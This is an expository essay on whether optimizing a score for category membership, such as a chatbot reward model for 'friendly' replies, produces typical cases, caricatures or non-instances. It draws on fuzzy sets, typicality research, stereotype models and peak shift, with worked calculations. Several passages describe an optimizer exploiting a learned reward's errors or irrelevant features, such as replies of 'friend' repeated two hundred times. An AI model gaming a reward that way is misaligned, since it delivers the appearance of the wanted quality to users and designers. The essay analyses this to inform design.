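# Does maximizing how well something fits a category produce caricatures?

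## What a degree of category membership measures

Many automated systems use one program to score how well each possible output fits a description, such as "friendly reply" or "picture of a face", and a second program, the *optimizer*, to search for the output with the highest score. Designers like this arrangement because people usually find it easier to recognize a good case than to write rules for producing one. The highest-scoring output might be a good ordinary example of the category, an exaggerated one, or something that nobody would put in the category at all.

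Suppose a shop wants friendly replies from its chatbot, and a customer writes that her parcel is late. The optimizer might return "Sorry about that! It's on the van now and should reach you by four", which is an ordinary good case. It might return four paragraphs praising the customer's patience, name and purchase, with a row of hearts under each. Most people would still call that friendly, but it is a *caricature*, a case that exaggerates, beyond the ordinary range, the features separating a category from its alternatives. Or it might return the word "friend" two hundred times because that string scores higher than any sentence. This would be a *non-instance*, something that scores high for a category although people would not count it as a member.

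The shop wants an *endorsed case*, an outcome that the designer would accept after seeing and understanding it. This is separate from the other three. A greeting-card company might happily accept the hearts, and the shop would reject the friendly reply about the van if the parcel is lost.

### Terms

A thing's *degree of membership* in a category is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far it belongs, with 1 meaning full membership. *Typicality* is how good an example of the category people judge it to be, and two full members can differ in typicality. According to the psychologists Smith, Osherson and colleagues, typicality ratings predict how quickly and accurately people classify a thing, how readily they recall it, and how early they learn it.

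A *prototype* is the central or average case of a category. Rosch and Mervis (1975) used the word for a category's clearest cases and best examples, but whether people judge the average case to be the best is an empirical question, so the two ideas need separate names. A *contrast category* is the set of alternatives that a learner had to tell the category apart from. The contrast category for friendly replies might be curt replies or formal ones, and the choice matters a good deal.

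An animal that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one often responds most strongly to a third stimulus, which differs from the unrewarded one in the same way the rewarded one does, but by more. Psychologists call this *peak shift*. A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one it imitates, as when a bird leaves its own egg to sit on a bigger painted one.

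The remaining terms come from machine learning. To score a quality such as friendliness, engineers usually show people two outputs at a time, ask which is better (a *pairwise preference*), and train a *reward model* on the answers to score new outputs, rather than writing the scoring rule by hand. They then train another model to produce outputs that score higher. *Overoptimization* means raising a learned score past the point where the quality it stands for begins to fall.

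To describe how hard someone has pushed on a score, one needs a starting point. The *reference distribution* is the outputs that the system would produce before anyone optimizes it for the score, each with its probability. *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it) measures in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, how far the optimized distribution *P* has moved from the reference distribution *Q*:

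$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 when nothing has changed. If the optimizer discards the worst-scoring nine tenths of the system's outputs and keeps the rest in their old proportions, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If it keeps only the best one in a million, the divergence is about 13.8 nats.

### Grades between 0 and 1

In ordinary set theory, a thing either belongs to a set or doesn't. This works well for "odd number" but poorly for "friendly" or "tall". In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) proposed a kind of class that allows degrees of membership. A *fuzzy set* A has a membership function that assigns every object x a number f(x) between 0 and 1, where a number closer to 1 means a higher grade of membership. An ordinary set is the special case in which f takes only the values 0 and 1.

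Zadeh's example is the set of numbers "much greater than 1". He gives 1 a grade of 0, 5 a grade of 0.01, 10 a grade of 0.2, 100 a grade of 0.95, and 500 a grade of 1. He admits the grades are subjective. Someone else might give 10 a grade of 0.3, and no calculation would show who was right.

The grade reaches its maximum of 1 at 500, and larger numbers such as 5,000 and five trillion must also have a grade of 1. Zadeh calls the points with the highest grade the *core* of the set, and the core of "much greater than 1" has no upper limit. An optimizer that uses only f has no reason to choose one point in the core over another.

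Zadeh also gave rules for combining grades. The grade of "not A" is 1 − f(x). The grade of "A and B" is the smaller of the two separate grades, and the grade of "A or B" is the larger, so a reply that is friendly to degree 0.9 and accurate to degree 0.4 is "friendly and accurate" to degree 0.4. Zadeh described the idea as "completely nonstatistical in nature". If 10 belongs to degree 0.2 to the class of numbers much greater than 1, that does not mean it has a one-in-five chance of being much greater than 1, since there is no uncertainty about which number 10 is.

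Some philosophers hold a parallel view about sentences. Nicholas Smith argues that any adequate account of vagueness needs degrees of truth between fully true and fully false. For example, "this man is tall" might be about half true of a man who is 1.80 m.

Philosophers have often objected to such theories. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, explains one problem with their rules for combining statements. If "John is tall" has the value 0.5, then so does "John is not tall", and the rule for "and" makes "John is tall and John is not tall" half true as well, but most people would call it simply false. If James is exactly as tall as John, the rule also makes "John is tall and James is not" half true, though nobody could sensibly assert it.

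Those objections concern the middle of the scale, but an optimizer moves toward the top, where degree theories look much more natural. "He is tall" is completely true of a man of 2.1 m and of a man of 2.4 m, so any sensible grading gives both a degree of 1. Height can keep increasing after the degree of tallness has reached its maximum, so we can't tell from a degree of 1 whether someone is just past the borderline cases or far beyond them.

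### What the number may record

People use "degree" for at least four quantities, and a score with the label "friendliness: 0.98" could be any of them.

The label might mean fullness of membership, which is what Zadeh had in mind, or it might mean typicality. The stock illustration of the difference is the robin and the penguin. Both are birds, and no informed person hesitates over either, so both have a degree of membership of 1. But English speakers judge the robin the more typical bird. Writing M for membership and T for typicality, as Hampton does:

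$$M_{bird}(robin)=M_{bird}(penguin)=1,\qquad T_{bird}(robin)>T_{bird}(penguin)$$

Psychologists measure M by asking people yes-or-no questions and counting the yes answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had thirty students decide, in two sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about whether bookends are furniture, and many changed their minds between sessions.

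If 60% of people say that chess is a sport, everyone may be unsure, or six in ten may firmly believe it while four in ten firmly disagree. Hampton thinks it is a mixture of the two, since in the 1978 data people contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted each other. Either way, the 0.6 describes how people use the word "sport", not the probability that chess is one.

A classifier, which is a program that sorts things into classes, usually gives a different measure, the probability that an item belongs to one class rather than any of the others available. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, describes this for a program that learns to name plants from labeled photographs. The last layer of the network produces a raw score for each class, called the *logit*, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, so the probability for one class also depends on the logits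 of the others. Suppose a phrase occurs in one friendly reply in a thousand and one curt reply in a hundred thousand. If friendly and curt replies are equally common, a reply with that phrase is friendly with probability 0.990. If a much stranger phrase occurs in one friendly reply in a million and one curt reply in a billion, the probability rises to 0.999. The stranger reply scores higher, but it would be odd to call it more typical.

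Égré points out a related difficulty. Sometimes even the most probable class has a low probability, and the sensible conclusion is that the item fits none of the classes. With only two classes, the probabilities can't show this, because they must add to 1. At least one of them is 0.5 or more, however little the item resembles anything in the training photographs.

Finally, the number might record how often judges prefer this item to another. This is the usual basis of a reward model. In the commonest version, the model assigns each output a reward r so that the gap between two rewards predicts how people will choose:

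$$P(\text{judges prefer } a \text{ to } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

A gap of 1 means judges choose a over b about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. The predictions depend only on these gaps, so adding 100 to every reward would change none of them. There is therefore no value of r at which a reply becomes fully friendly, and r has no ceiling. Even when two replies are both as friendly as anyone could want, judges may prefer one because it is longer or better spelled.

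These quantities can differ widely for a single reply, such as the hearts-and-kettle one. Its degree of membership is probably 1, since nobody would deny that it is friendly in some way. Its typicality is low if people judge replies by how closely they resemble ordinary ones, and high if they judge by how strongly friendly they are. The probability that it is friendly and not curt may well be higher than for the plain reply about the van. Whether judges would prefer it depends on who they are and what the engineers asked them. Someone has to specify which quantity the score records before anyone can calculate where its highest value lies.

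### Does typicality settle membership?

Psychologists and linguists have argued for decades over whether membership (M) and typicality (T) are the same thing. If they are, a good measure of typicality also measures membership; otherwise, it can still be wrong about what belongs to the category.

Osherson and Smith (1997), in *On typicality and vagueness*, argue that typicality (T) and membership (M) are different functions. As Hampton reports their case, a robin and a penguin differ in T but not in M, so the two can't be the same function. They add that T has no upper limit, whereas M can't exceed 1. A perfect apple that is also perfectly red is a better example of a red apple than of an apple. If it is also round and shiny, it is an even better example of a round shiny red apple, and one can keep adding adjectives. For some categories, more extreme members are also more typical. A person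 becomes a more typical bully as he becomes more aggressive and hateful, with no obvious limit.

Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, use logic to reach the same separation. They replace fuzzy sets with *supervaluations*. An item's degree of membership is the share of all permissible sharp lines through the doubtful cases that leave the item inside the category. If the doubtful region for tall men runs from 170 to 180 cm, a man of 172 cm is tall on a fifth of the lines, so M = 0.2. This avoids the problem with contradictions, because nobody is on both sides of any one line. But every man above 180 cm is tall on every line. The method therefore can't distinguish among clear members, and typicality needs its own account.

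Kamp and Partee also sort concepts by type, as De Vries (2018) explains in *Gradable nouns as concepts without prototypes*. "Red" and "chair" have prototypes, and similarity to the prototype determines membership. "Bird" and "grandmother" have prototypes that don't determine membership, since a grandmother is a woman with grandchildren, whether or not she has grey hair and knits. "Tall" is vague and has no prototype, because there is no greatest possible height. De Vries adds a grammatical test. A window can be completely open, so openness has a maximum, but a person can't be completely tall. On that test "friendly" looks closer to "tall", because "incredibly friendly" is ordinary English and "maximally friendly" isn't. However, "friendly" covers several qualities (warmth, patience, informality), and some of them may have a maximum while others don't.

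Hampton answers that the arguments from the robin and from the missing upper limit don't prove what they claim. Two quantities can behave quite differently and still depend on a single variable. He offers a pair of functions:

$$f(x)=\frac{e^x}{1+e^x},\qquad g(x)=e^x$$

At x = 5, the first is 0.993 and the second is 148. At x = 10, the first is 0.99995 and the second is over 22,000. x completely determines both, but the first has an upper limit and the second grows without one.

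His *threshold model* has the same shape. Underneath both judgments lies the similarity S of a thing to what people have in mind for the category. Typicality rises with S and may never level off. Membership is 0 while S is low, climbs through the doubtful region and then levels off at 1. With S_L and S_H as the bottom and top of the doubtful region, and the threshold S_T halfway between them, he gives this curve as one illustration:

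$$M=\begin{cases}0 & S\le S_L\\[2pt] 2\left(\frac{S-S_L}{S_H-S_L}\right)^2 & S_L<S\le S_T\\[2pt] 1-2\left(\frac{S_H-S}{S_H-S_L}\right)^2 & S_T<S<S_H\\[2pt] 1 & S\ge S_H\end{cases}$$

For "tall", height takes the place of similarity, and the doubtful region might run from 170 to 190 cm. A man of 175 cm then gets 0.125, a man of 180 cm gets 0.5, a man of 185 cm gets 0.875, and everyone from 190 cm up gets 1. On this account, the robin and the penguin both get 1 because both are past S_H, even though the robin is further past it.

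Data support the model. Hampton took 482 items in 17 categories from McCloskey and Glucksberg's study and plotted each item's average typicality rating against the share of people who put it in the category. The points closely follow an S-shaped curve. He also fairly objects that supervaluations don't explain why people accept some doubtful cases more readily than others, such as tomatoes and avocados over pumpkins or olives as fruit. A theory that counts the possible ways to draw a category's boundary needs some basis for that order. Height provides one for "tall", but it is hard to see what besides similarity could provide one for "fruit".

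The 482 items, though, were familiar things with familiar names, and nobody had built one to drive up a rating, as an optimizer would. The data therefore don't show what happens to membership far beyond the ordinary range, and Hampton's asides suggest that it need not stay at 1. A person may become so violent that "psychopath" replaces "bully" as the right word. A piano note that rises far enough becomes inaudible and is no longer a high note. In both cases membership falls while the underlying quantity, violence or pitch, keeps rising, which a curve that never falls can't represent. Hampton also treats experiments in which typicality and category judgments diverged as outside the scope of his paper.

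Neither side has to be right about every category. Where a fact or a definition decides membership, as with grandmothers and odd numbers, separating membership from resemblance seems plainly correct. The number 12 is very similar to 11 but is not at all odd. No such fact or definition decides what counts as "friendly", so Hampton's picture of one scale with a threshold is more natural there. "Helpful answer" falls in between. People judge it largely by resemblance to other helpful answers, but a helpful answer also has to be true, and resemblance can't make it true.

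### An optimizer set to reach 1

The dispute was never about optimizers, but the two positions lead to different expectations of one.

Suppose first that membership and typicality are separate, and that the score measures membership. A score of 1 then guarantees only that the result is a full member of the category. A penguin and a robin would both score 1 as birds, even though the robin is more typical. Which member the search returns depends on where it starts and how it moves. If a search for a friendly reply starts among curt ones, changes a few words at a time and stops as soon as the score reaches 1, it will probably return a reply that has only just become friendly, which is about as far from a caricature as a full member can be. A search that starts among love letters could return something very different with the same score.

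On this view, the danger is using a typicality score for a category defined by something other than typicality. An optimizer for the typical grandmother could return a grey-haired woman with knitting, two cats and a tin of biscuits who has no grandchildren. She would not be a grandmother, even if the score matched every human rating of typicality.

In Hampton's model, anything similar enough is a member, because membership is just a matter of similarity. If a non-member gets a high score, the score must be measuring a different similarity from the one people use, and the remedy is to measure theirs better. On Kamp and Partee's view, improving the typicality score would not help with the grandmother, and the designer would have to check whether she has grandchildren.

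Under the threshold model, an optimizer told to "reach 1" can stop at S_H on the curve above. Pushing further raises typicality without adding to membership. Whether that does harm depends on the category, because the extra push leads towards the middle of a category with a central prototype but outward in one with an extreme built in, like "bully".

All of this assumes that the curve reaches 1. Hampton considers the alternative, in which M approaches 1 without reaching it, so that every difference in typicality becomes a difference in membership. He finds this counterintuitive, since it would make mountains furniture to some infinitesimal degree. But the formulas that turn a classifier's logits into probabilities also approach 1 without reaching it. On such a curve an optimizer can never reach the maximum, and the item with the highest M is the one with the highest score on the underlying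 unbounded scale.

Égré draws a curve of this kind for "tall" by treating the threshold as uncertain, with an average of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 185 cm is tall to degree 0.84. A man of 210 cm scores about one part in a billion below 1. A man of 240 cm scores so close to 1 that a computer working to the usual sixteen digits rounds his score to exactly 1. No one would call one of these two men tall and the other not quite tall, but an optimizer comparing their scores would pick the man of 240 cm.

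## How to calculate where the highest degree lies

On Égré's curve for "tall", a taller man never scores lower than a shorter one, so a search for the highest degree has no stopping point. Other ways of scoring a category have a highest point, and for a simple category a few lines of algebra are enough to find it.

Suppose a single number x measures how warm a reply is. The shop's friendly replies follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation, or *spread*, of 1. The contrast category is curt replies, which follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and the same spread. The two kinds are equally common. With p for the density of friendly replies and q for the density of curt ones:

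$$p(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2},\qquad q(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x+1)^2/2}$$

About two thirds of friendly replies lie between 0 and 2, and about one in 30,000 lies above 5. The plain reply about the van might be near 1 and the one with the hearts near 5.

### Similarity to the prototype, or probability of belonging

If the score is similarity to the prototype, a natural formula is exp(−(x−1)²/2), which peaks at the prototype, x = 1, with a value of 1, and falls off on both sides. Any other formula that falls with distance from the prototype also peaks there. Curt replies don't appear in the formula, so replacing them with another contrast category wouldn't move the peak.

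If the score is the probability that a reply is friendly and not curt, Bayes' rule gives it as p/(p+q). When the two spreads are equal, the squared terms in the exponents cancel and leave

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=2x,\qquad P(\text{friendly}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

| x | Similarity to the prototype | Probability of being friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 0.982 |
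| 3 | 0.135 | 0.9975 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.99995 |

The probability that a reply is friendly keeps rising with x and never reaches a maximum. Friendly replies at x = 5 are about 3,000 times rarer than at their mean, but curt replies there are about 22,000 times rarer than friendly ones, and the probability depends only on the ratio between the two.

Moving the contrast category while keeping the friendly replies the same changes how steeply the score rises and can reverse its direction. If the contrast category were curt replies with a mean of −3, ln(p/q) would be 4x + 4, which is steeper but still has no maximum. If it were gushing replies with a mean of 3, ln(p/q) would be 4 − 2x, and maximizing it would favor ever colder replies.

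The assumption that the two kinds are equally common matters much less. If curt replies were 99 times as common, every probability in the table would be lower. But the ratio would change only by a constant factor, so the score would still rise all the way along the line.

A score based on judges' preferences can be the probability score in another form. Suppose engineers show judges many pairs of replies, each with one friendly and one curt reply, and the judges always choose the friendly one. Under the usual formula for pairwise preferences, the reward that best predicts their choices is ln(p/q), or 2x, plus an arbitrary constant. A reply at 6 then gets 2 points more than a reply at 5, even if no judge saw either. If the judges instead compared friendly replies with each other and chose the more ordinary one, the reward would peak at 1.

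Economists have used the same ratio to explain stereotypes. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) defines a group's *exemplar* as the type with the largest ratio of frequency in the group to frequency in a comparison group. On this account, people over 65 come to mind as typical Floridians because they are more common in Florida than in the rest of the United States, even though most Floridians are younger. When the ratio rises steadily along an ordered scale, as it does here, the model implies that people will imagine the group's average as more extreme than it is.

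In one version of the model, a person multiplies the true frequency of each type by (p/q)^θ, where θ sets how strongly the contrast distorts memory. Applied to the replies, this gives another bell curve with a spread of 1. Its mean is 1 + 2θ, which rises without limit as θ increases. When θ is 1, the average friendly reply that comes to mind is at 3, and only one in 44 real friendly replies is further out.

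The ratio doesn't always favor rare cases. Bordalo and colleagues also consider types with no particular order, such as hair colors. If the types that are common in one group are rare in the other, the most common type in each group is its exemplar. In their example, Swedes are mostly blond and other Europeans mostly dark-haired, so blond is both the most distinctive and the most common hair color among Swedes. If both groups rank the types in the same order, the most common type is not the exemplar for at least one of them. An optimizer that picks from a short menu of stock greetings might therefore return an ordinary one, even with a probability score.

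The word *typical* is ambiguous in this way. *Stereotype bias* (2010) points out that a group's typical features can describe the group's center or what sets it apart from other groups, and calls a profile built from the distinguishing features a "caricatural stereotype".

### How broad the contrast category is

The probability score does have a maximum if the contrast category is broader than the wanted one. Suppose the shop's contrast category takes in sarcasm, sales patter and form letters as well as curt replies, so that its mean is still −1 but its spread is 2. The squares no longer cancel:

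$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\ln 2-\frac{(x-1)^2}{2}+\frac{(x+1)^2}{8}$$

The slope is −(x−1) + (x+1)/4, which is zero at x = 5/3. The probability of being friendly peaks there at 0.796, then falls to 0.667 at x = 3 and 0.057 at x = 5. A reply at 5 is now about 17 times as likely to be something other than friendly as to be friendly. The best-scoring reply is only a little warmer than average, so it isn't a caricature.

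In general, let the wanted category have mean μ and spread σ, and the contrast category mean ν and spread τ. If τ is larger than σ, the highest score is at

$$x^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2(\mu-\nu)}{\tau^2-\sigma^2}$$

The second term is the displacement from the prototype, always on the side away from the contrast category. (The psychologist Kenneth Spence's theory of peak shift also combines two curves, but subtracts one from the other instead of dividing.) Keeping everything else in the example fixed and changing only τ gives:

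| Spread of the contrast category | Location of the highest score | Probability at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.5 | 0.99993 |
| 1.5 | 2.60 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.796 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.794 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.911 |

A very broad contrast category moves the maximum back to the prototype. Its density hardly changes over the range where friendly replies lie, so dividing by it barely changes the shape of p. The probabilities in the last column are a poor guide to how exaggerated the highest-scoring reply is. The reply with a top score of 0.911 is almost exactly average, while the one with a top score of 0.881 is 1.6 spreads above average.

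The displacement also grows with the spread of the wanted category. With τ = 2, it is 0.13 if σ is 0.5 and 2.57 if σ is 1.5, and it disappears if all friendly replies are identical. In the model in *Stereotype bias*, which compares a group with the whole population around it, more varied groups also get more exaggerated stereotypes, and a group of one person matches its stereotype exactly.

If the contrast category is narrower than the wanted one, the formula gives the point with the lowest score, not the highest. For example, if curt replies have a mean of −1 and a spread of 0.5, the score is lowest at x = −1.67 and rises in *both* directions from there. A reply at −4, far colder than nearly all the curt replies, gets a probability of 0.992 of being friendly. Curt replies vary so little that a reply this cold is more likely to be a very unusual friendly one. The reply is not actually friendly,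 but the score is calculated correctly, because 0.992 is the right probability if the two categories really have these distributions and every reply belongs to one of them.

*A Note on Over- and Under-Representation Among Populations with Normally-Distributed Traits* (2021) proves that, of two normal populations, the one with the greater variance dominates both tails, whatever the means are. If the variances are equal, the one with the higher mean dominates the right tail. A very small difference in spread can therefore determine whether there is a highest score. In the running example, the highest score is at about 100 if the contrast spread is 1.01, but there isn't one if the spread is 0.99. Few real data sets could distinguish those two spreads, so in practice the designer wouldn't know whether the score had a maximum.

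Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness*, give a reason to think that people's sense of a good example works partly like this ratio. They define how representative an observation d is of a hypothesis h as

$$R(d,h)=\ln\frac{P(d\mid h)}{P(d\mid \text{not } h)}$$

and take a weighted average over the alternatives for the bottom line. Their illustration is a coin that is probably fair but might have two heads or might be weighted to land heads three times in five. Five heads in a row and a particular mix of three heads and two tails are equally likely from a fair coin, but R is −2.85 for the run of heads and 0.59 for the mix. The run is a poor example of a fair coin because a two-headed coin explains it so much better.

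When the alternatives include every possible normal distribution, which is about as broad as a contrast category on a line can be, the most representative sample has the same mean and variance as the category, so it does not exaggerate the category. Its members also do not all cluster at the prototype, so a set of examples differs in this respect from a single example. When 135 students rated sets of three birds as samples of birds in general, a robin, an eagle and a seagull scored 6.3 out of 10 and three robins scored 5.1, although other students had rated the robin as the most representative single bird.

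It is less clear how much better the ratio predicts people's judgments than plain similarity does. In a separate study, 278 students rated how representative four coin sequences were of four kinds of coin. The ratio's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.94, likelihood alone at 0.87 and a similarity model at 0.92. The similarity model had the advantage of more adjustable parameters, but a gap of 0.02 is still too small to settle which score people use. This matters because the ratio and similarity can be highest at very different points.

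### Contrast categories on both sides

A designer can also stop the drift outward by including alternatives on the far side. Let the shop add gushing replies with a mean of 3 and a spread of 1, and let curt and gushing replies each be half as common as friendly ones. The ratio of the contrast density to the friendly density is then

$$\tfrac12 e^{-2x}+\tfrac12 e^{2x-4}$$

which is smallest at x = 1. The probability of being friendly is 0.881 there, exactly as it was with curt replies alone, but it drops to 0.663 at x = 2 and 0.213 at x = 3. The two groups together have a mean of 1, and a maximum at the prototype is also what the earlier formula gives whenever ν = μ.

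The maximum depends only weakly on the balance between the groups. If curt replies are k times as common as gushing ones, the maximum is at 1 + ¼ ln k, which is 1.55 for k = 9 and 2.73 for k = 999. Even a few examples beyond the prototype keep the maximum at a finite distance, but they need to be reasonably common for it to be close to the prototype.

The bad examples also need to be in the right place. If the shop collects only absurdly gushing replies, with a mean of 7, and makes them as common as the curt ones, the point with the highest score moves out to 2.86. Friendly replies that are too warm but not absurdly gushing fall between the two groups of bad examples, so no nearby bad examples lower their score.

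### Scores that are flat at the top

Hampton's membership curve levels off at 1, so many replies can share the highest score. Suppose the curve begins to rise at x = −0.5 and reaches 1 at x = 0.5. About 69% of friendly replies are above 0.5, and they all tie for the highest score, including the plain reply and the one with the hearts.

Another criterion has to break the tie, often effort. If warm words take longer to write and the shop wants full membership in the least writing time, the answer is x = 0.5, the quickest reply that still qualifies. It might read "Parcel arrives by four, thanks". This is the opposite of a caricature because it has as little as possible of what separates friendly replies from curt ones.

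If the optimizer maximizes membership minus a penalty for warmth, the optimum is slightly lower still. Hampton's curve is nearly level just before it reaches 1, so a small reduction in warmth lowers the penalty with almost no loss of membership. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of warmth, the best total is at x = 0.475, where membership is 0.999.

Minimizing effort doesn't always favor a more restrained reply. Praise may take less effort to produce than a correct delivery time, and then the easiest friendly reply is the one with the hearts. Zimmermann (2001), in *Fuzzy Set Theory—and Its Applications*, gives a simple example in which a second goal favors the largest value. A board of directors wants the largest possible dividend, provided that it lies between 0 and 6%. The constraint doesn't rank the permitted dividends, so the other goal determines the answer, which is 6%. In the same way,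 a shop that accepts any friendly reply but also pays for the time customers spend reading could end up with the most effusive reply it has space for.

### Joining two requirements

In *Decision-making in a fuzzy environment*, Bellman and Zadeh (1970) proposed a way to choose among options when the goal and the constraint are both matters of degree. The goal and the constraint each have a membership function, which gives every option a grade. Under Zadeh's rule for "and", an option's combined degree is the smaller of its two grades, and the best choice is the option with the highest combined degree.

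Zimmermann sets out their example. The goal is that x should be substantially larger than 10, and the constraint is that x should be in the vicinity of 11. For x above 10 the two membership functions are

$$G(x)=\frac{1}{1+(x-10)^{-2}},\qquad C(x)=\frac{1}{1+(x-11)^4}$$

and G is 0 for everything else.

| x | Substantially larger than 10 | In the vicinity of 11 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
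| 11 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 11.5 | 0.692 | 0.941 | 0.692 |
| 11.75 | 0.754 | 0.760 | 0.754 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.990 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

With the goal alone, x would increase without limit, because G always rises and never reaches 1. With both the goal and the constraint, the highest degree is about 0.755, at x of about 11.75, where the two curves cross. Raising x increases the degree below that point, where the goal has the smaller grade, and decreases it above that point, where the constraint does.

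Applying the same rule to the probability score for friendly replies also prevents extreme results. If the shop takes the smaller of 1/(1+e^(−2x)) and the similarity to the prototype, the highest degree is 0.938, at x = 1.36. Limiting how far the optimizer can move from the reference distribution has a similar effect.

Someone still has to choose the curves, and the result depends heavily on them. If "in the vicinity of 11" gave the same grade at five times the distance from 11, the best x would be about 13.6 and its degree would be 0.93. The higher degree comes from a laxer requirement, so it doesn't make 13.6 a better choice.

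If even the highest degree is low, this can show that two requirements conflict. Zimmermann returns to the board of directors example and replaces the firm limits with two requirements, that the dividend be "attractive" to shareholders and "modest" for the sake of wage negotiations. The two curves cross at 3.5%, where the combined degree peaks at only 0.34, so no dividend satisfies both requirements well.

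Bellman and Zadeh accepted that other ways of combining grades might suit other contexts. For example, multiplying the two grades moves the best x in their example from 11.75 to 11.48. Zimmermann objects that neither the minimum nor the product lets a high grade on one requirement make up for a low grade on another, even though managers make such trade-offs in nearly every decision.

He is surely right about managers, but an optimizer can exploit a trade-off in a way that a manager wouldn't. If the shop adds the reward 2x to an accuracy score between 0 and 1, half a unit of extra warmth makes up for a complete loss of accuracy, and the optimizer can always add more warmth. Under the minimum rule, no amount of warmth can make up for that loss.

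Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Nguyen report in *Why It Is Important to Precisiate Goals* that in many applications it works better to make a vague goal precise before optimizing it. In the example above, the designer would first decide what "substantially larger than 10" is for, and could then ask for 12 if that were enough.

### Many features and a learned score

All these calculations assume that one known number describes each reply, that this number follows an exact normal distribution in each category, and that the score has no errors. Real replies and pictures have thousands of features, and engineers estimate the score from examples.

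With many features, the score has a maximum only if the contrast category is broader than the wanted one in every direction. Suppose friendly and curt replies have the same average length, but the spread in length is 1 for friendly replies and 0.9 for curt ones. A reply whose length is 10 units from the average gains about 11.6 in ln(p/q), as much as it would gain from 5.8 extra units of warmth. The optimizer could then raise the friendliness score by making replies absurdly long or short, although length doesn't indicate friendliness in ordinary replies.

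Small differences also add up. Suppose friendly and curt replies differ on average by only 0.02 on each of 10,000 independent features with a spread of 1. Together, the features separate the two categories by 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, the same distance as in the running example. To move a reply from x = 1 to x = 5, the optimizer needs to change each feature by only 0.04 of a spread. Someone who checked the features one at a time would find nothing unusual, but the whole reply would be warmer than all but one in 30,000.

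Even similarity to the prototype becomes a less safe measure when there are many features. With 10,000 independent features, nearly every real member lies about 100 standard deviations from the prototype, because small departures from the average accumulate. A reply that is exactly average on every feature is therefore unlike real replies. It exaggerates nothing, so it isn't a caricature, but it may be oddly bland, and people may not judge it the best example.

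Errors in the learned score make things worse, because searching for the highest score also favors candidates whose scores are too high. Suppose a million candidates are all fully friendly and should score 1, but the learned score has independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The winner will score about 1.05, only because its error is nearly five standard deviations above average. A real model's errors are unlikely to be so uniform. They tend to be largest where the model had few training examples, and an optimizer will move into those regions if the score keeps rising there. The word "friend" repeated two hundred times could therefore win even if an ordinary reply has the highest true degree of friendliness.

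## What discrimination training does to animals and people

In a discrimination experiment, an animal gets a reward for responding to one stimulus, such as a green light, and nothing for responding to another, such as a slightly yellower one. The experimenter then shows it a range of stimuli, most of them new, and counts the responses to each. If the animal responded according to similarity to the rewarded stimulus, the count would be highest there. If it responded according to the probability that a stimulus belongs with the rewarded one rather than the unrewarded one, the count would keep rising with distance from the unrewarded stimulus, as it did for the friendly replies. Most laboratory animals instead show peak shift, and the count falls beyond the peak. People quite often show the steady rise.

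### Spence's two gradients

Guttman and Kalish (1956) rewarded pigeons for pecking at light of a single wavelength and then varied the wavelength. The pigeons generally pecked most at the trained wavelength and less the further the light was from it in either direction (Alcalá, Lee and Urcelay, 2026, *When time matters*). Psychologists call the resulting bell-shaped curve a *generalization gradient*.

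Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937 that discrimination training produces two such gradients. Rewards build a tendency to respond (*excitation*), which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar ones. Unrewarded responses build a tendency to hold back (*inhibition*), which spreads in the same way from the unrewarded stimulus. How strongly the animal responds to any stimulus depends on the excitation minus the inhibition at that stimulus.

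To work an example, let x be the distance from the rewarded stimulus, measured in widths (standard deviations) of the excitation gradient. Positive values of x lie on the side away from the unrewarded stimulus, which is at −d. If the two gradients have equal widths and inhibition is half as strong as excitation, the net response is

$$R(x)=e^{-x^2/2}-\tfrac12\,e^{-(x+d)^2/2}$$

With the two stimuli one width apart (d = 1), this gives:

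| x | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response | Ratio of excitation to inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 | 1.2 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 | 3.3 |
| 0.29 | 0.959 | 0.218 | 0.741 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.006 | 0.130 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.0002 | 0.011 | 66 |

The net response peaks about 0.29 widths past the rewarded stimulus. At the rewarded stimulus (x = 0), the excitation curve is level and the inhibition curve is steep, so a small step further from the unrewarded stimulus reduces inhibition a good deal and excitation hardly at all. Beyond the peak, excitation falls faster than inhibition, so the net response drops.

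Setting the slope to zero gives an equation for the location of the peak:

$$x=\tfrac12\,(x+d)\,e^{-xd-d^2/2}$$

For d = 2 the shift is only about 0.11 widths, because very little inhibition reaches the rewarded stimulus from two widths away. The shift is largest, at 0.32 widths, when the stimuli are about 0.7 widths apart, and it shrinks if they are closer.

The last two columns of the table show why Spence's theory and the probability calculation give different results for extreme stimuli. At x = 3 both gradients are close to zero, so their difference is too, even though excitation is 66 times as strong as inhibition. An animal that divided excitation by inhibition would respond more at 3 than at 0.29. If the gradients have equal widths and inhibition is no stronger than excitation, the peak of their difference is always less than one width past the rewarded stimulus, however close or far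 apart the two stimuli are.

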